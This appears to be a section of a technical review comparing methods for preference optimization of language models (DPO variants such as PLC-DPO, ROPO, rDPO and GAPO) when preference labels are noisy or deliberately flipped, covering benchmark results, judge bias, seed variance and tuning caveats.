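The number 57 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the benchmarks share trained policies and there are only ten pairings of a dataset with a model, each trained once per method. The overall means also depend heavily on HH-Golden. Without it, PLC-DPO averages 55.6% and "rDPO" 47.1%. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, PLC-DPO is level with DPO.

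ROPO nearly matches PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback but has by far the worst single result, 12.7%. That score came from Qwen2.5-7B trained on Nectar and tested on Anthropic's prompts, where the other methods scored between 45% and 50%. The same trained model did badly on all seven benchmarks, with a best score of 43.9%. Llama-3-8B trained with ROPO on the same data scored 40.5% to 53.1%, so the 12.7% may partly reflect one bad run.

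On Nectar, ROPO's average over three benchmarks against DPO trained on the same labels rose from 25.9% with the original labels to 56.5% after 20% of the labels were flipped and 69.3% after 30% were. PLC-DPO's average rose from 50.0% to 56.5% and 72.3%. The two methods were also close on ORPO-mix, where ROPO was slightly ahead at 20% flips (62.0% against 60.5%). ROPO drops a fifth of the pairs even when few labels are wrong, so it must discard some correct ones. That can't fully explain its low average on the original Nectar labels, though, because the same filter did well on unaltered UltraFeedback.

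The "rDPO" baseline may not be the method of Chowdhury and colleagues. The paper's list of baselines cites a 2024 method by Park and colleagues, which corrects DPO for answer length, not flipped labels. The citation could be a mistake, since the related-work section cites Chowdhury and colleagues for correcting random flips. However, the appendix gives no loss or flip rate for the baseline that would confirm this.

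The baseline's scores fit the length correction somewhat better. With 20–30% of labels flipped, it won only 40–48% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same labels, whereas in Luo and colleagues' test, rDPO with the true flip rate never did worse than DPO. But rDPO with a badly chosen flip rate could also score this low. Until someone establishes which loss produced these scores, they shouldn't count for or against rDPO.

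### Flips tied to answer length

Cho, Kim and Kim developed Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), which weights preference pairs without estimating noise. For each batch, it finds the small parameter change that would most reduce the batch's average margin. It applies this change temporarily, measures how far each pair's margin drops, and then restores the parameters. The pairs with the largest drops get the smallest weights in the real update.

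Like the earlier method SimPO, GAPO defines its margin as the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, without a reference policy. DPO's closed-form derivation therefore doesn't apply to it. GAPO's extra measurement makes each training step take roughly twice as long as SimPO's.

The group trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues with two kinds of label flips. One was random, and the other depended on answer length, so that the corrupted data favoured shorter answers. The table shows how often the trained policy ranked the two answers in a test pair correctly.

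| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
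| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

When labels are flipped at random, GAPO and Dr. DPO perform about equally well, and flipping 20% of labels lowers plain DPO's accuracy by less than half a point. Flips tied to response length do far more damage. Dr. DPO still performs well when 10% of labels are flipped this way, but from 20% onwards its accuracy is lower than plain DPO's and below 50%, so it ranks most test pairs incorrectly.

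Dr. DPO probably fails here for the same reason as under Yang and colleagues' targeted attack. It gives more weight to pairs with low losses, and once the policy has learned a simple pattern such as length, the flipped pairs are the ones with low losses.

GAPO is more accurate than DPO at 20% and 30%, but ties with it at 40%. DPO's accuracy is lower with 10% length-based flips than with 20%, which suggests that differences of two or three points in this table could be due to chance.

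GAPO's weights are only loosely related to whether a label is flipped. With 20% of labels flipped at random, after one epoch 30.1% of labels were flipped in the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, and 16.9% in the fifth with the highest. In a test on Mistral-7B with the same flip rate, GAPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.8%, against 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 25.1% for SimPO. On clean labels GAPO had scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%, so flips lowered GAPO's score by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0. GAPO scored higher than SimPO in both conditions but was no more robust to flips by this measure.

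### Labels that nobody flipped on purpose

Artificially flipping labels lets the experimenter compare results with those from the clean data, but real errors follow patterns and include ties and differences of taste. Few comparisons use naturally noisy labels, and those that do show much smaller advantages.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's original dialogue data. Average win rates against DPO were 56.5% for PLC-DPO, 53.1% for ROPO, 52.0% for the baseline called "rDPO" and 46.7% for RE-PO. Every method eventually made the model worse, because the answers in this older dataset are not as good as those the model already wrote, and correcting labels can do little when both answers in a pair are poor. Only PLC-DPO had a checkpoint with a higher reward on Anthropic's prompts than the model had before preference training.

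The comparison by Afzali and colleagues gives rDPO no consistent advantage on unaltered labels:

| Model and data | DPO | IPO | rDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-13B, Anthropic's dialogues | 56.9% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| OPT-13B, Reddit summaries | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| OPT-13B, UltraFeedback | 61.3% | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Anthropic's dialogues | 78.8% | 83.4% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Reddit summaries | 64.2% | 61.8% | 67.0% |
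| Qwen2.5-14B, UltraFeedback | 78.1% | 78.5% | 72.4% |

rDPO beats DPO in two rows out of six, and its average is about a point lower. These are single runs, so the fair reading is that the three losses performed about equally. They give no support to the small lead that Chowdhury and colleagues found for rDPO on Anthropic's data.

Changing the labels helped more than changing the loss. Afzali and colleagues trained a small model on 30% of the labelled pairs, used it to relabel the rest, and weighted each pair by the small model's confidence. With rDPO, the average score rose from 56.3% to 62.7% for OPT-13B and from 73.5% to 77.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. With DPO, the gains were about two points. Because the confidence comes from a separate model, the policy's own mistakes can't be reinforced through the weights.

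The small models' labels matched the original labels on only about 64% of Anthropic's pairs. The small models' labels may still have been better for training, or they may just have been closer to the scores of the reward model used to evaluate the results.

### Judges, seeds and tuning

Both of the wide comparisons and most of Afzali and colleagues' test used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge, so these results share any biases it has. Cho and colleagues checked some of their results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 76.9% with the reward model as judge and 61.3% with Claude, for the same answers. ROPO's fell from 71.9% to 55.0%. PLC-DPO still ranked above ROPO, but the advantage of both methods over DPO shrank by more than half.

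Answer length can also inflate a win rate. In the Mistral-7B test with 20% flips, GAPO led Dr. DPO by 6.6 points in raw win rate but by only 0.4 points after correction for length. The win rates in the two wide comparisons are not corrected for length.

Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't require a judge, but it measures something different from win rate. In Luo and colleagues' test, the two measures ranked the methods in nearly the reverse order, with conservative DPO first in accuracy and last in win rate. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered plain DPO's win rate by 15.5 points and its accuracy by 1.4 points. Random flips mostly shrink margins without changing their sign, so accuracy is a poor test of resistance to them. It is more useful for testing resistance to flips tied to length, which can reverse what the policy prefers.

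Changing only the random seed can shift results as much as changing the method. Cho and colleagues compared three DPO runs with one of the three, and the average win rate on Vicuna was 41.3%. The reference run scores 50% against itself, so the other two must have averaged about 37%, although they used the same method and data. Cho and colleagues also used Vicuna, with single runs, to test the effect of added label flips. In that test, PLC-DPO scored higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%.

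Independent replication is rare. Luo and colleagues come closest for PLC-DPO. Using unaltered labels and the same model and benchmark as the method's developers, they found a win rate of 53.8% against DPO, compared with the developers' 52.5%. But they also used the developers' recipe and evaluation code, so any flaw in those would affect both results. RE-PO and Dr. DPO had shown gains in their developers' tests, but were no better than DPO on average when Cho and colleagues ran them on unaltered UltraFeedback data. This isn't a full test of RE-PO, because its main idea is to tell annotators apart and UltraFeedback's labels come from a single model.

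Tuning probably also favours the new methods. Both wide comparisons used the same β and learning rate for DPO at every flip rate, although a lower β would offset some of the shrinkage. Luo and colleagues chose RW-DPO's main setting using one of the noisy runs that they also report. But PLC-DPO's advantage doesn't depend on one lucky choice, since it beat DPO at all 24 settings in a sensitivity test on unaltered UltraFeedback, with average win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%.

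The models trained in these comparisons had at most 14 billion parameters. Both wide comparisons also used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train a small number of added weights. Adapters may make it harder for a policy to memorise individual flipped labels, so noisy labels could do more harm in full fine-tuning of a larger model than they did in these tests.
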